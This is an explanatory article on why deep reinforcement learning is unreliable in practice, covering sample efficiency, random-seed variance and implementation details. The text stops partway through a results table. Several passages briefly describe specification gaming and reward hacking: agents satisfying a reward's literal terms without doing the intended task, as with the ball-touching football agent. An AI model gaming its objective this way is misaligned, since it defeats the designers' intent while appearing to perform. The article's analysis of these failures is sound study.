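# Specification gaming and the reliability of deep reinforcement learning in practice

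## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what would make it reliable?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a robot's body and surroundings, is called its environment. In deep RL, a neural network with many layers chooses the agent's actions, estimates its future reward, or does both. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) traces the field to two older sources. The idea of learning from rewards came from behaviourist psychology, and most of the mathematics came from optimal control, the engineering theory of how best to control a system. Early RL worked only on small problems. Deep networks extended it to larger ones in the 2010s, when one agent learned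 to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and another, AlphaGo, beat a human world champion at Go.

### Agent, environment and return

One example task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The pendulum is a rod hanging from a pivot with a motor in it. At each short time step, the agent reads the state (the rod's angle and speed), picks an action (how much torque the motor applies), and receives a new state and a reward. The reward is higher the closer the rod is to upright. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In deep RL the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode.

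Maximising the next reward alone would be a mistake. If the motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, the agent has to swing it away from the top first to build up speed, and so give up reward now for more later. RL therefore maximises the return, the sum of rewards from the present step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps collects a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns slightly less, 0.84. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.95, with ten steps a second, the agent looks ahead on the order of two seconds, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than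 one per cent of its undiscounted value. Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

### Two ways to learn

One family of methods learns how good each action is and derives the policy from that. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

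Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The update moves the old guess towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Murphy illustrates this with a column of three squares and an exit below the last one that gives a reward of 1. All guesses start at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. When the agent first reaches the exit by chance, the value of moving down from the bottom square becomes 1. In the second episode the middle square's value becomes 0.9, and in the third the top square's becomes 0.81, so the effect of the reward spreads back one square per episode.

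When a table can hold all the values, Q-learning provably reaches the right ones, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. A pendulum has a continuum of angles and speeds, so a network has to estimate Q instead, and the proof no longer applies. Every correction to the network also shifts the target it is moving towards, because the same network supplies the guess about s′. Researchers call the dangerous combination the "deadly triad": a function approximator such as a network, guesses that build on other guesses, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. Murphy gives a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct values are all zero, yet the parameters grow without bound. The deep Q-network (DQN), the system behind the Atari results, kept the problem under control in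 practice by training on random samples of past experience and by updating the target only periodically.

The other family adjusts the policy directly. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and θ for the network's parameters. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, runs one episode and then changes the parameters like this:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

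The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the action just taken becomes more probable. The formula multiplies this term by the return that followed and sums the results over the episode. Actions followed by a high return become more likely, and those followed by a negative return become less likely. This suits a motor whose torque can take any value, because the agent doesn't have to search for the best action at each step. The updates are noisy, however, because an episode may go well by luck, and the update then strengthens everything the agent did in it, useful or not. Most practical methods reduce the noise by subtracting the return the agent would normally expect from that state, so that an action is strengthened only when the result is better than usual. A second network, called the "critic", often learns this expected return in much the same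 way as Q-learning does, and the policy is called the "actor". Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method distinguished by a limit on how far each update can move the policy.

### Learning from its own data

In supervised learning, the kind behind most image classifiers, the data is a fixed collection of examples, each labelled with the right answer. A classifier's mistakes don't change the examples it trains on. An RL agent learns from what happens when it acts, so its current policy determines what it can learn next. A pendulum agent that never gets the rod above the horizontal, for example, gets no experience of balancing it. Arulkumaran and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating a building, whose choice of route decides which rooms it sees. The feedback is also less informative than a labelled answer, because a reward is a score that doesn't show what the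 better action would have been, and it may arrive long after the action that earned it.

The agent has to balance exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far, against exploring, which means trying something else in case its estimates are wrong. The crudest rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action some fixed fraction of the time. Boltzmann exploration instead makes an action more likely the better it looks. Murphy compares the two rules on a choice between actions with estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random a tenth of the time picks the second action 95% of the time, though the two are nearly tied, while a Boltzmann agent at a standard setting picks it 55% of the time. Neither rule accounts for what the agent has yet to discover. In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google Brain, writes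 that an agent collects junk data if it explores too much and settles into mediocre habits if it explores too little. He guesses that an agent that happens on good examples early improves much faster than one that doesn't, and that an unlucky agent can end up learning nothing.

### Rewards, models and simulators

The difficulty of exploration depends a good deal on the reward. A sparse reward gives points only for finishing the task, such as 1 when the rod stands upright and 0 otherwise. It is easy to state correctly but hard to learn from, because an agent that has never succeeded has received 0 for everything it has tried. A shaped reward also gives points for partial progress, as the pendulum's angle-based reward does. This guides the agent from the first step, but it can change which behaviour is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching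 the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a shaping bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score of how promising a state looks. The agent receives the bonus when it moves to a more promising state and loses it when it moves back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The theorem covers only bonuses of this form, and designers often add others by hand.

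The methods above are model-free, meaning the agent never learns to predict what its environment will do. A model-based agent learns to predict which states follow from its actions, and uses those predictions to plan or to practise on simulated experience. The usual reason to learn a model is to improve sample efficiency, so that the agent needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. However, errors in the model can carry over into the plan.

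Many copies of a simulator can run at once, and a simulated fall breaks nothing, whereas every trial on a physical machine takes time and wears out parts. Many teams therefore train in simulation and then run the policy on hardware, a step known as sim-to-real transfer, which fails if the simulator's friction or masses are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition to control a double pendulum, which is two linked rods driven by a single motor. One team recorded the real machine's movements, searched for the physical parameters that best reproduced them in simulation, and trained on several of the resulting simulators at once so that the policy would not depend on the quirks of any one. Another team used a model-based method, MC-PILCO, and learned its model from recordings of the hardware instead.

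### Four senses of "reliable"

People who call deep RL reliable or unreliable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Repeatability means that training gives similar results each time. The usual test is to train several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Irpan did this ten times on the single pendulum, a task he describes as tiny, and three of the runs failed. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes variation in performance within a training run, between runs, and between trials after training has stopped. For each, it measures both the ordinary spread and the worst cases. The algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most consistent. Results can still depend on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports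 an estimated effect of RL training that was positive on two seeds and negative on a third.

Robustness means that the trained agent copes with conditions it did not train in. An agent could pass the repeatability test ten times out of ten with one pendulum rod and still drop a heavier rod every time. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built test environments whose physical properties could be fixed, vary within a moderate range, or take extreme values outside it. This let them test interpolation, where the new conditions resemble those of training, separately from extrapolation, where they do not.

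Reliability also depends on fidelity, which is whether a high reward means that the agent did what the designer wanted. Irpan shows a pendulum policy that "mostly works". It applies exactly the torque that cancels gravity, so the rod stays motionless at a slant. If the reward is for being near vertical, such a policy can score fairly well without ever completing the task. The reward is sound here, since holding the rod upright would earn more, but the agent stopped short of that. A more troubling case is specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome.

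The double-pendulum competition guarded against that. Its performance score favours swing-ups that finish quickly, move smoothly and keep energy, torque and speed low, but a failed swing-up scores zero. Without that rule, a controller that left the motor off would get full marks on everything except time.

The fourth sense of reliability is competitiveness, or whether deep RL beats simpler methods with an acceptable amount of experience, computation and engineers' time. An agent can be repeatable, robust and faithful to its task and still be a poor choice. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried random changes to the parameters of linear policies on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. Their method matched the best sample efficiency reported at the time and used at least 15 times less computation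 than the fastest competing model-free method.

For pendulums, the natural alternative to RL is model predictive control. An engineer writes down the equations of motion, and a computer works out the best sequence of torques over a short horizon, applies the first, and plans again at the next step. If the equations are accurate, the controller needs no training. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025) and *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2026) describe such controllers for the third and fourth editions of the same competition, where model-free RL had been doing well.

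The 2024 edition also shows how far the tests can come apart for a single method. In the simulation round Wiebe and colleagues scored performance and robustness separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robustness score is the share of swing-ups that still succeed when the organisers alter the physical parameters, add noise or delay to the signals, or disturb the motors. These are the finalists' results on the version of the task with the motor at the elbow:

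| Controller | Type | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | model-free | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| AR-EAPO | model-free | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| EvolSAC | model-free | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| MC-PILCO | model-based | 0.31 | 0.24 |

On these numbers, MC-PILCO looks like a poor choice. Its team then retrained it on recordings from the real machine, and the new policy withstood unpredictable pushes very well on the hardware. Wiebe and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which captured effects that the simple mathematical model leaves out. The score of 0.24 belonged to the earlier policy and was a poor guide to what the method could do with better data.

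## Why did researchers say in 2018 that deep RL did not work?

In a February 2018 essay, Irpan wrote that whenever people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He was criticising how deep RL behaved in experiments, and wrote that he wouldn't have been working on it if he didn't expect it to improve. He also thought the field's papers gave newcomers a false picture of it, because researchers run into failures far more often than they write about them.

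Some of his evidence concerned badly designed rewards, agents that failed outside their training conditions, and runs that failed because of an unlucky random seed. He also complained that deep RL needed an enormous amount of experience and that simpler methods often did the same job better, and both complaints would have held even without those problems.

### Eighty-three hours of Atari

The most common test of deep RL was a set of Atari games. To compare results across games, researchers rescale each score so that 0 stands for random play and 1, or 100%, for the score of a human tester:

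human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN and trained a separate agent on each of 57 games. Irpan estimated from the learning curve that the median score passed 100% of human performance after about 18 million frames. That is 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games that most people pick up within a few minutes. It was still good progress, since the previous record was 70 million frames and the original DQN hadn't reached 100% after 200 million. Rainbow's median eventually rose to 223%, so Irpan was objecting to the amount of training it needed rather than to its final performance.

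The second most popular tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which the agent controls a simple robot. The agent receives the position and speed of every joint, so it has no images to interpret, yet these tasks still took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn. In a DeepMind project on simulated parkour, 64 workers ran for over 100 hours, which comes to 6,400 CPU hours if each worker is one processor, as Irpan assumed. The running impressed him, but he put the amount of training orders of magnitude above a practical level. He conceded that this hardly matters for a game, where experience is very easy to generate, but experience is harder to get in most real-world settings.

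### Planning and classical control

Irpan wrote that other methods usually perform better than deep RL if only final performance matters. He thought simulated robots from 2012 compared well with the parkour agents. Those robots used model predictive control to plan their movements in close to real time, with no training. On Atari, an off-the-shelf tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, easily outscored a trained DQN.

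He acknowledged that these comparisons weren't fair, because the planners could try out actions in the simulator before committing to them and a model-free agent can't. But he thought they were relevant, because a person who needs a working robot doesn't care whether the comparison was fair, and because they raise the question of why anyone with a good model would train a policy at all. An algorithm that assumes almost nothing about its task has to learn from samples what engineers already know and could have written down. Boston Dynamics, the company most people associated with impressive robots, mostly used classical control.

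Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning with a learned model on problems from control theory. In the simplest, a controller has to move an object along a line to a target without using much force. At each step, the object's position changes by its velocity, and its velocity changes by the force applied. The model-based method applied random forces for ten steps, fitted linear equations to the results, and computed the best controller for those equations. That controller was nearly optimal. A policy-gradient method needed thousands of times as many samples. One model-free method that learns values did as well as the model-based one, so on this problem the policy-gradient method needed more samples because it searched for a policy directly.

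Recht's explanation is partly that some methods get more equations from each step than others. If d numbers describe the state, a program that learns a model gets d equations per step, one for each number it tried to predict, while a program that learns values gets one. Policy gradients have a further weakness because they respond to the size of the reward as well as to differences in it. Subtracting a million from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but he estimates that this makes the plain method about a million times slower. He couldn't get his policy gradient to converge without the usual remedy of subtracting an average reward.

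His second problem was a toy data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source gets 1% hotter at every step and picks up a further 1% of its neighbours' temperature. A small error in the fitted equations can make a source appear to cool by itself, and the controller then gives it too little cooling. The simple model-based method often failed in this way. A version that also estimated the error in its model and planned for the worst case did much better. The model-free methods were still far behind with ten times as much experience, and the value-learning method that had done very well on the first problem did worse than random search.

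Both problems favour model-based methods, since linear equations describe them exactly. Recht defended their use by arguing that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw. He also cited harder problems, in which model predictive control kept MuJoCo's walking robots upright even with a poor model, because replanning at every step corrects many of the model's errors. The gaits looked considerably better than those typical of RL. This evidence weakens the objection that planners do better only because they have access to the true simulator. Recht concluded that, for continuous control, machine learning seemed better suited to fitting models than to choosing actions directly.

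### The cheetah on its back

Training can also fail even when the reward is well designed. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards and earns reward for its speed. Irpan showed a run in which it learned to travel on its back. He guessed that early random movements sometimes made the robot fall forwards, which earned more reward than standing still, so falling forwards became a habit. The robot would then have learned that one burst of force turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once it was landing on its back every time, shuffling along that way would have been easier to learn than getting up and running.

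Such a policy is a local optimum, meaning that small changes don't improve it, although a very different policy would earn far more reward. A cheetah that always ends up on its back also gathers a lot of experience of lying down and almost none of running. In another failed run, the network's random initial settings made a two-jointed arm apply nearly full force at both joints. The arm was soon spinning so fast that stopping it would have taken several well-chosen actions in a row, which the policy never produced in that run.

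Irpan distinguished these poor local optima from reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get more reward than the intended solution would give, whereas the cheetah got less. He thought poor local optima were much more common. Researchers had proposed many remedies since the 1980s, such as giving the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. These sometimes helped, but he knew of none that worked consistently across environments.

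### What did work

Irpan also looked for products that used deep RL, which were surprisingly hard to find. His best examples were two Google projects, one to reduce data centres' power use and one, AutoML Vision, to design image-recognition networks automatically. He also knew of research and demonstrations, such as a self-driving model car from Audi and work on dividing large computations among processors. He expected to find deep RL in recommendation systems but believed that older methods still dominated there. He thought it more likely that deep RL wasn't robust enough for wide use than that the people who had made it work were keeping quiet.

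From the research successes he drew up a list of conditions that make learning easier. None is strictly necessary.

- Experience is nearly unlimited, as it is in Atari, Go and chess.
- The developers have simplified the problem. OpenAI's first bot for the battle game Dota 2 handled only the early game, one against one, with the same character on both sides.
- The agent can train against itself. He suspected that this works because both sides then improve at the same pace.
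- The reward is easy to define and hard to game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- If the reward has to pay for partial progress, it does so often. A bot for a fighting game could get feedback from every hit it landed or took.

Using RL to design neural networks met several of these conditions. The reward was the finished network's accuracy on held-out images, which is what the designers wanted, and even an increase from 70% to 71% gave the agent useful feedback. The agent found a state-of-the-art design after trying 12,800 networks, which is few by the standards of deep RL, though each attempt required training a whole network.

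### Other diagnoses

Irpan mostly criticized the algorithms, but others thought the field had set itself the wrong problem. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018), Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford graduate student, asked readers to imagine learning a board game from a friend who explains which moves are legal but not what they mean or how to score. After thousands of games, the reader might just manage to win. Most RL agents learn this way, which Kurenkov thought absurd when people could give them instructions, demonstrations or practice on related tasks.

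Deep RL's famous victories at games didn't change his mind. He called Go perhaps the "hardest easy problem", because the player sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance and a computer can simulate a game with little computation. Dota 2 is harder, but OpenAI's team of agents needed thousands of years' worth of play and 128,000 processor cores. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five a day about 11,500 years.

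One argument for learning from scratch is that a program without human preconceptions can surpass humans, as AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero did. Kurenkov answered that prior knowledge needn't restrict what an agent learns later. He saw no reason why a program that started from human games, as the original AlphaGo did, couldn't become just as strong.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, started from the machines that companies might want to control. They listed nine difficulties that simulated benchmarks mostly leave out:

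1. The agent may have to learn from old logs that some other controller produced.
2. It gets few samples from the real system.
3. There may be a huge number of possible states and actions.
4. It must respect safety limits, during training as well as afterwards.
5. It can't observe everything that matters, such as wear in a motor.
6. The reward may be vague or combine several aims.
7. Operators want to understand its decisions.
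8. It has to choose actions as fast as the machine needs them.
9. Sensors, motors and rewards may respond late.

A more efficient algorithm directly addresses only the second. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built the challenges into a set of simulated control tasks and measured their effect on leading algorithms. Researchers proposed remedies, but in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) found that they had mostly tested them in simulation and that too few had studied several challenges together.

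Shie Mannor of the Technion, an Israeli university, argued that most of the effort in a practical project goes into defining the problem, and that the choice of algorithm matters less. His *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* describes a usable system as one that can explain what it does, cope with unfamiliar conditions and detect when it is performing badly. Engineers can test it and replace its parts throughout its working life, and it improves with more data and computing power. He thought agents based on DQN had only the last of these properties, and he called solving Go or Dota 2 a great exercise in scale and nothing more. He wrote that nothing so far indicated that pessimists were wrong to say RL basically works only with huge amounts of data, on problems where the agent can overfit the test itself.

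### Forecasts and a reply

Irpan was more hopeful than that, and named several ways in which deep RL might improve. An agent would have more to learn from if it predicted parts of its environment as an extra task, or learned a model of the world and practised inside it. He thought such models were the key to sample efficiency, but that learning them from images was usually too hard. An agent could also avoid starting with nothing by carrying over what it had learned on earlier tasks, or by beginning with supervised learning and using RL only for fine-tuning, as the first AlphaGo did. He also suggested that people might train the reward function on human ratings, and that more varied training environments could make learning easier. Faster hardware would help too, though he doubted it would fix everything.

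He added that the field's problems might matter less to users than to scientists. Suppose a finance company trains a trading agent with three random seeds, and in live tests one version loses 2% of revenue, one changes nothing and one gains 2%. The company can use the third. This works if the company can test all three safely and the gain isn't luck.

Two years later, Tessler, from Mannor's university, declared the problem largely solved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*. He wrote that researchers now had methods that needed less data, learned from logs or human preferences, escaped bad local optima more easily, and carried over to new conditions. He was explicit that he judged whether deep RL "works" by how consistently it succeeded. A few years earlier, training had succeeded with some random seeds and failed completely with many others. He no longer saw this as a major issue, because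 agents consistently found good solutions with better algorithms and a great deal of parallel training.

This standard is easier to meet than Irpan's. Parallel training needs many copies of the environment, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had pointed out that there is often only one copy of a real system. Tessler's examples also show how much results depended on tuning. In published results, an algorithm called TD3 failed completely to make a simulated humanoid walk, but with a little adjustment he made it competitive with the best methods. It worked well with a discount factor of 0.99 on a hopping robot but needed a longer horizon on a swimming robot. He couldn't tell how much of new algorithms' advantage over old ones came from the algorithms themselves and how much came from more careful tuning by their inventors.

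### From 83 hours to two

Sample efficiency is the easiest of these claims to check, because researchers have kept using the same games. The Atari 100k test allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. An action lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, which is about as long as the human tester had to practise. These are the median scores of four agents, relative to the human:

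| Agent | Play per game | Median score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 925 hours | 96% | 26 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 83 hours | 100% | 57 |
| Reworked Rainbow (2021) | 46 hours | 206% | 53 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | under 2 hours | 109% | 26 |

The third row comes from *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). The original Rainbow had reached only about 70% at that point in training. The last row is EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on DeepMind's MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and searches it for good moves. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the sets of games differ, but Rainbow used about 45 times as much experience as EfficientZero.

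MuZero did poorly with so little data. It trained its model only on rewards, values and search results, and a few numbers per step weren't enough to learn how a game works. EfficientZero also trains the agent to predict its own internal description of the next screen. The agent compares this prediction with the description it forms when the screen arrives, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. It also predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the exact moment of each point, because that timing is often a guess. It relies less on the recorded results of old play, which came from a worse policy, and searches again with the current one. Removing the first change cut the median score from 109% to 34%, and the others mattered less. These results support Irpan's guess that richer learning signals would help, and here those signals also made a model learned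 from images useful.

But a good median can hide complete failures. EfficientZero beat the human tester on 14 of the 26 games. It scored 414 against the human's 30 in Breakout, but only 97 against 69,571 in Private Eye.

Planning turned out not to be essential. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, a model-free descendant of DQN that exceeded human level on the same test, measured by the interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of all runs). BBF learns more from each observation by updating its network eight times per step, whereas DQN updates once every four steps. This many updates can fit a network too closely to its first experiences, so BBF periodically resets its last layers completely, moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, and relearns from its stored experience. It also predicts its own future internal states,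 much as EfficientZero does, and its performance fell substantially without these predictions.

According to Murphy, the most important ingredient was a larger network of a kind developed for image recognition. In 2018 Irpan had quoted Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that such designs did not help in RL because the bottleneck was the feedback, not the network. This was half right, because the larger network helped only in combination with the other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without making those changes, its performance collapsed. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) raises the question of whether combining several networks could prevent this collapse.

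Other researchers have kept improving agents that practise inside a learned model of the game, called a world model. DreamerV3 (2023) gets an interquartile mean of 0.487 on Atari 100k, about half the human level. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of an existing agent, Simulus, from 0.990 to 1.092. A common fault is that objects split in two or vanish during imagined play, so the method lets the model copy pieces of the previous frame instead of generating each one afresh. The paper compares only world-model agents, so it doesn't rank the method against BBF. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses a single model for all 26 games and gets a human-normalised score of 110.4%, whereas DQN needed a separate network for each game.

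After these results, the 83 hours in Irpan's essay can no longer count as a limit of deep RL. But "human level" here means an interquartile mean of 1, which ignores the worst quarter of runs, so an agent can fail completely at six of the 26 games and still score above it. A stricter measure averages how far runs fall short of the human score and gives no credit for exceeding it. An agent at human level in every run would get 0, and the method of Kim and colleagues gets 0.376. The human score also comes from a tester with two hours' practice. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares Rainbow with human world records instead. Even after the full 200 million frames, Rainbow's median score was 4.2% of the way from random play to the record.

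Researchers might also have fitted their designs to these particular 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running BBF on 29 other games. It did worse there, but so did the original DQN, and after two hours of play BBF still roughly matched DQN's final scores. They took this as a sign that the gain was real.

Part of the reduction in experience comes from using more computation. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero took about 8.5 hours per game on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores, while BBF took ten hours on half of one GPU and a single CPU core. The range is wider among world-model agents. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that, on one consumer graphics card, DreamerV3 takes around four hours to learn a game and DIAMOND takes about six days.

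The Atari 100k benchmark limits agents to 100,000 steps, but that many can still take a long time if each step is slow. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe systems in which one decision lasts an hour or even months. At one step an hour, 100,000 steps would take more than 11 years.

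## Why can the same algorithm succeed on one run and fail on the next?

Irpan's ten pendulum runs used the same code and settings, so luck alone decided that seven worked and three failed. He wrote that in deep RL "a 30% failure rate counts as working," but if his supervised learning code had done no better than chance 30% of the time, he would have been sure it had a bug. Implementing the algorithm took him six weeks instead of the two or three he expected, even though it was already published and he could ask its first author questions. Software bugs caused the delay, and they were hard to find because a failed run looks much the same whether the cause is a bug, a bad setting or bad luck.

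Irpan also pointed to published results on a version of HalfCheetah with a sparser reward, in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost nothing. His own ten pendulum runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. With three failures in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%.

A run has many sources of randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including the network's starting parameters, random events in the environment, exploratory actions and the order in which the agent revisits stored experience. Graphics processors add a little more randomness because they don't always do the same arithmetic in the same order, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge.

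### How a small difference grows

Because an RL agent collects its own training data, luck early in a run can determine what it learns later. A pendulum agent that happens to swing the rod over the top in its first few episodes becomes more likely to do so again, which gives it more practice at balancing. Irpan theorized that an agent without such luck becomes more and more confident that anything new it tries will fail.

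Deep networks can't be the whole reason for seed variance, since a method without them can fail just as often. Mania and colleagues tested a random search that uses no neural network or value estimates and always starts with every policy parameter at zero. They ran it with 100 seeds on each of six simulated locomotion tasks. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of them and only 20% of the time on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Some failed runs just needed more training, while others ended in local optima. The simulated humanoid sometimes learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

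Methods that learn values can also diverge because they "bootstrap", or correct one guess using another. A program with a single adjustable parameter w is enough to show how. Suppose it estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next state as 2w. The episode ends after the second state and no step earns any reward, so the right answer is w = 0. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1. When the program learns from the move between the two states, it shifts its estimate w towards the discounted value of the second state, 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w:

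w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

Raising w also raises the target, so the estimate never catches up. Learning from the end of the episode has the opposite effect, because the target there is the true value, 0:

w ← w + 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 2w) = 0.6w

The extra factor of 2 appears because the second estimate moves twice as fast as w. If the program makes six harmful updates for every corrective one, w shrinks by 5% per round toward zero. If it makes seven, w grows by 3% per round indefinitely. An agent that learns from complete episodes gets equal numbers of both updates and is safe, but one that learns from an uneven collection of old experience may not be. In a deep network, many shared parameters link the estimates for different states, and chance partly determines which states dominate the data.

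In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues found a case in which both mechanisms may be at work. DDPG is an actor-critic method that trains on stored experience. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to knock over, it beat the three other algorithms they tried. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily, it came last, with an average return of 1,632 and a 95% interval from 607 to 2,370. Henderson and colleagues argue that random exploratory actions often made the robot fall, which made the values hard to learn. TRPO, a policy-gradient method and the predecessor of PPO, had a much narrower interval on the same task, from 2,854 to 3,076.

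### What five seeds can show

If each run of a method succeeds with probability 0.7, the number of successes k in five runs follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [5! / (k! (5 − k)!)] × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 16.8% |

Suppose a researcher compares two identical methods, using five seeds for each. They get the same number of successes with probability P(0)² + P(1)² + … + P(5)², which is 27%. They differ by exactly one with probability 2 × [P(0)P(1) + P(1)P(2) + … + P(4)P(5)], which is 43%. In the remaining 30% of comparisons, one method beats the other by at least two successes. Five successes against three looks like a clear improvement, and if failed runs score close to zero, one method's average score is also about 40% lower.

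Five seeds are also too few to detect real improvements reliably. A method that cut the failure rate from 30% to 10% would come out ahead in only 66% of such comparisons, tie in 24% and lose in 10%. Trying many changes and picking the best makes false improvements more likely. If a researcher tests ten changes that leave the failure rate at 30%, with five seeds each, there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds on all five. Even with 42 seeds per method, the typical error in the difference between two success rates is still ten percentage points.

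*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some researchers reported only their best few runs.

Mania and colleagues' result on Walker2d shows how a small test can make a method look more reliable than it is. They first tested their method on three seeds, as others did, and it reached the target score after an average of 24,000 episodes. If the true success rate was 20%, and the two tests counted success in the same way, the chance of success on all three seeds was less than 1%. But they had picked the settings that did best on those same three seeds, so the settings probably suited those seeds better than others.

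### The same algorithm in different code

To test the effect of seeds, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one example shows that results from five seeds can be badly misleading, but not how often they are.

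"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports experiments that varied one setting at a time, with five seeds for each. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged a return of 2,201 with two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Another test multiplied every reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change which policy is best but does change the size of the numbers the network has to learn. DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01. The effect differed in other environments, so the researchers couldn't recommend a scale that works everywhere.

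Different implementations of the same algorithm could perform very differently. With the same settings on HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code averaged 1,939, while the versions in the rllab and OpenAI Baselines libraries averaged 834 and 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would have beaten TRPO or lost badly to it, depending on which implementation it was compared with.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced one well-known improvement to details of this kind. PPO usually does better than TRPO, and researchers credited this to PPO's main idea, called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. But the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes that its paper barely mentioned or left out. Among other things, it rescaled rewards and observations,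 started the network from specially chosen parameters and gradually lowered the learning rate. None of these depends on clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return below:

| Algorithm | Extra changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
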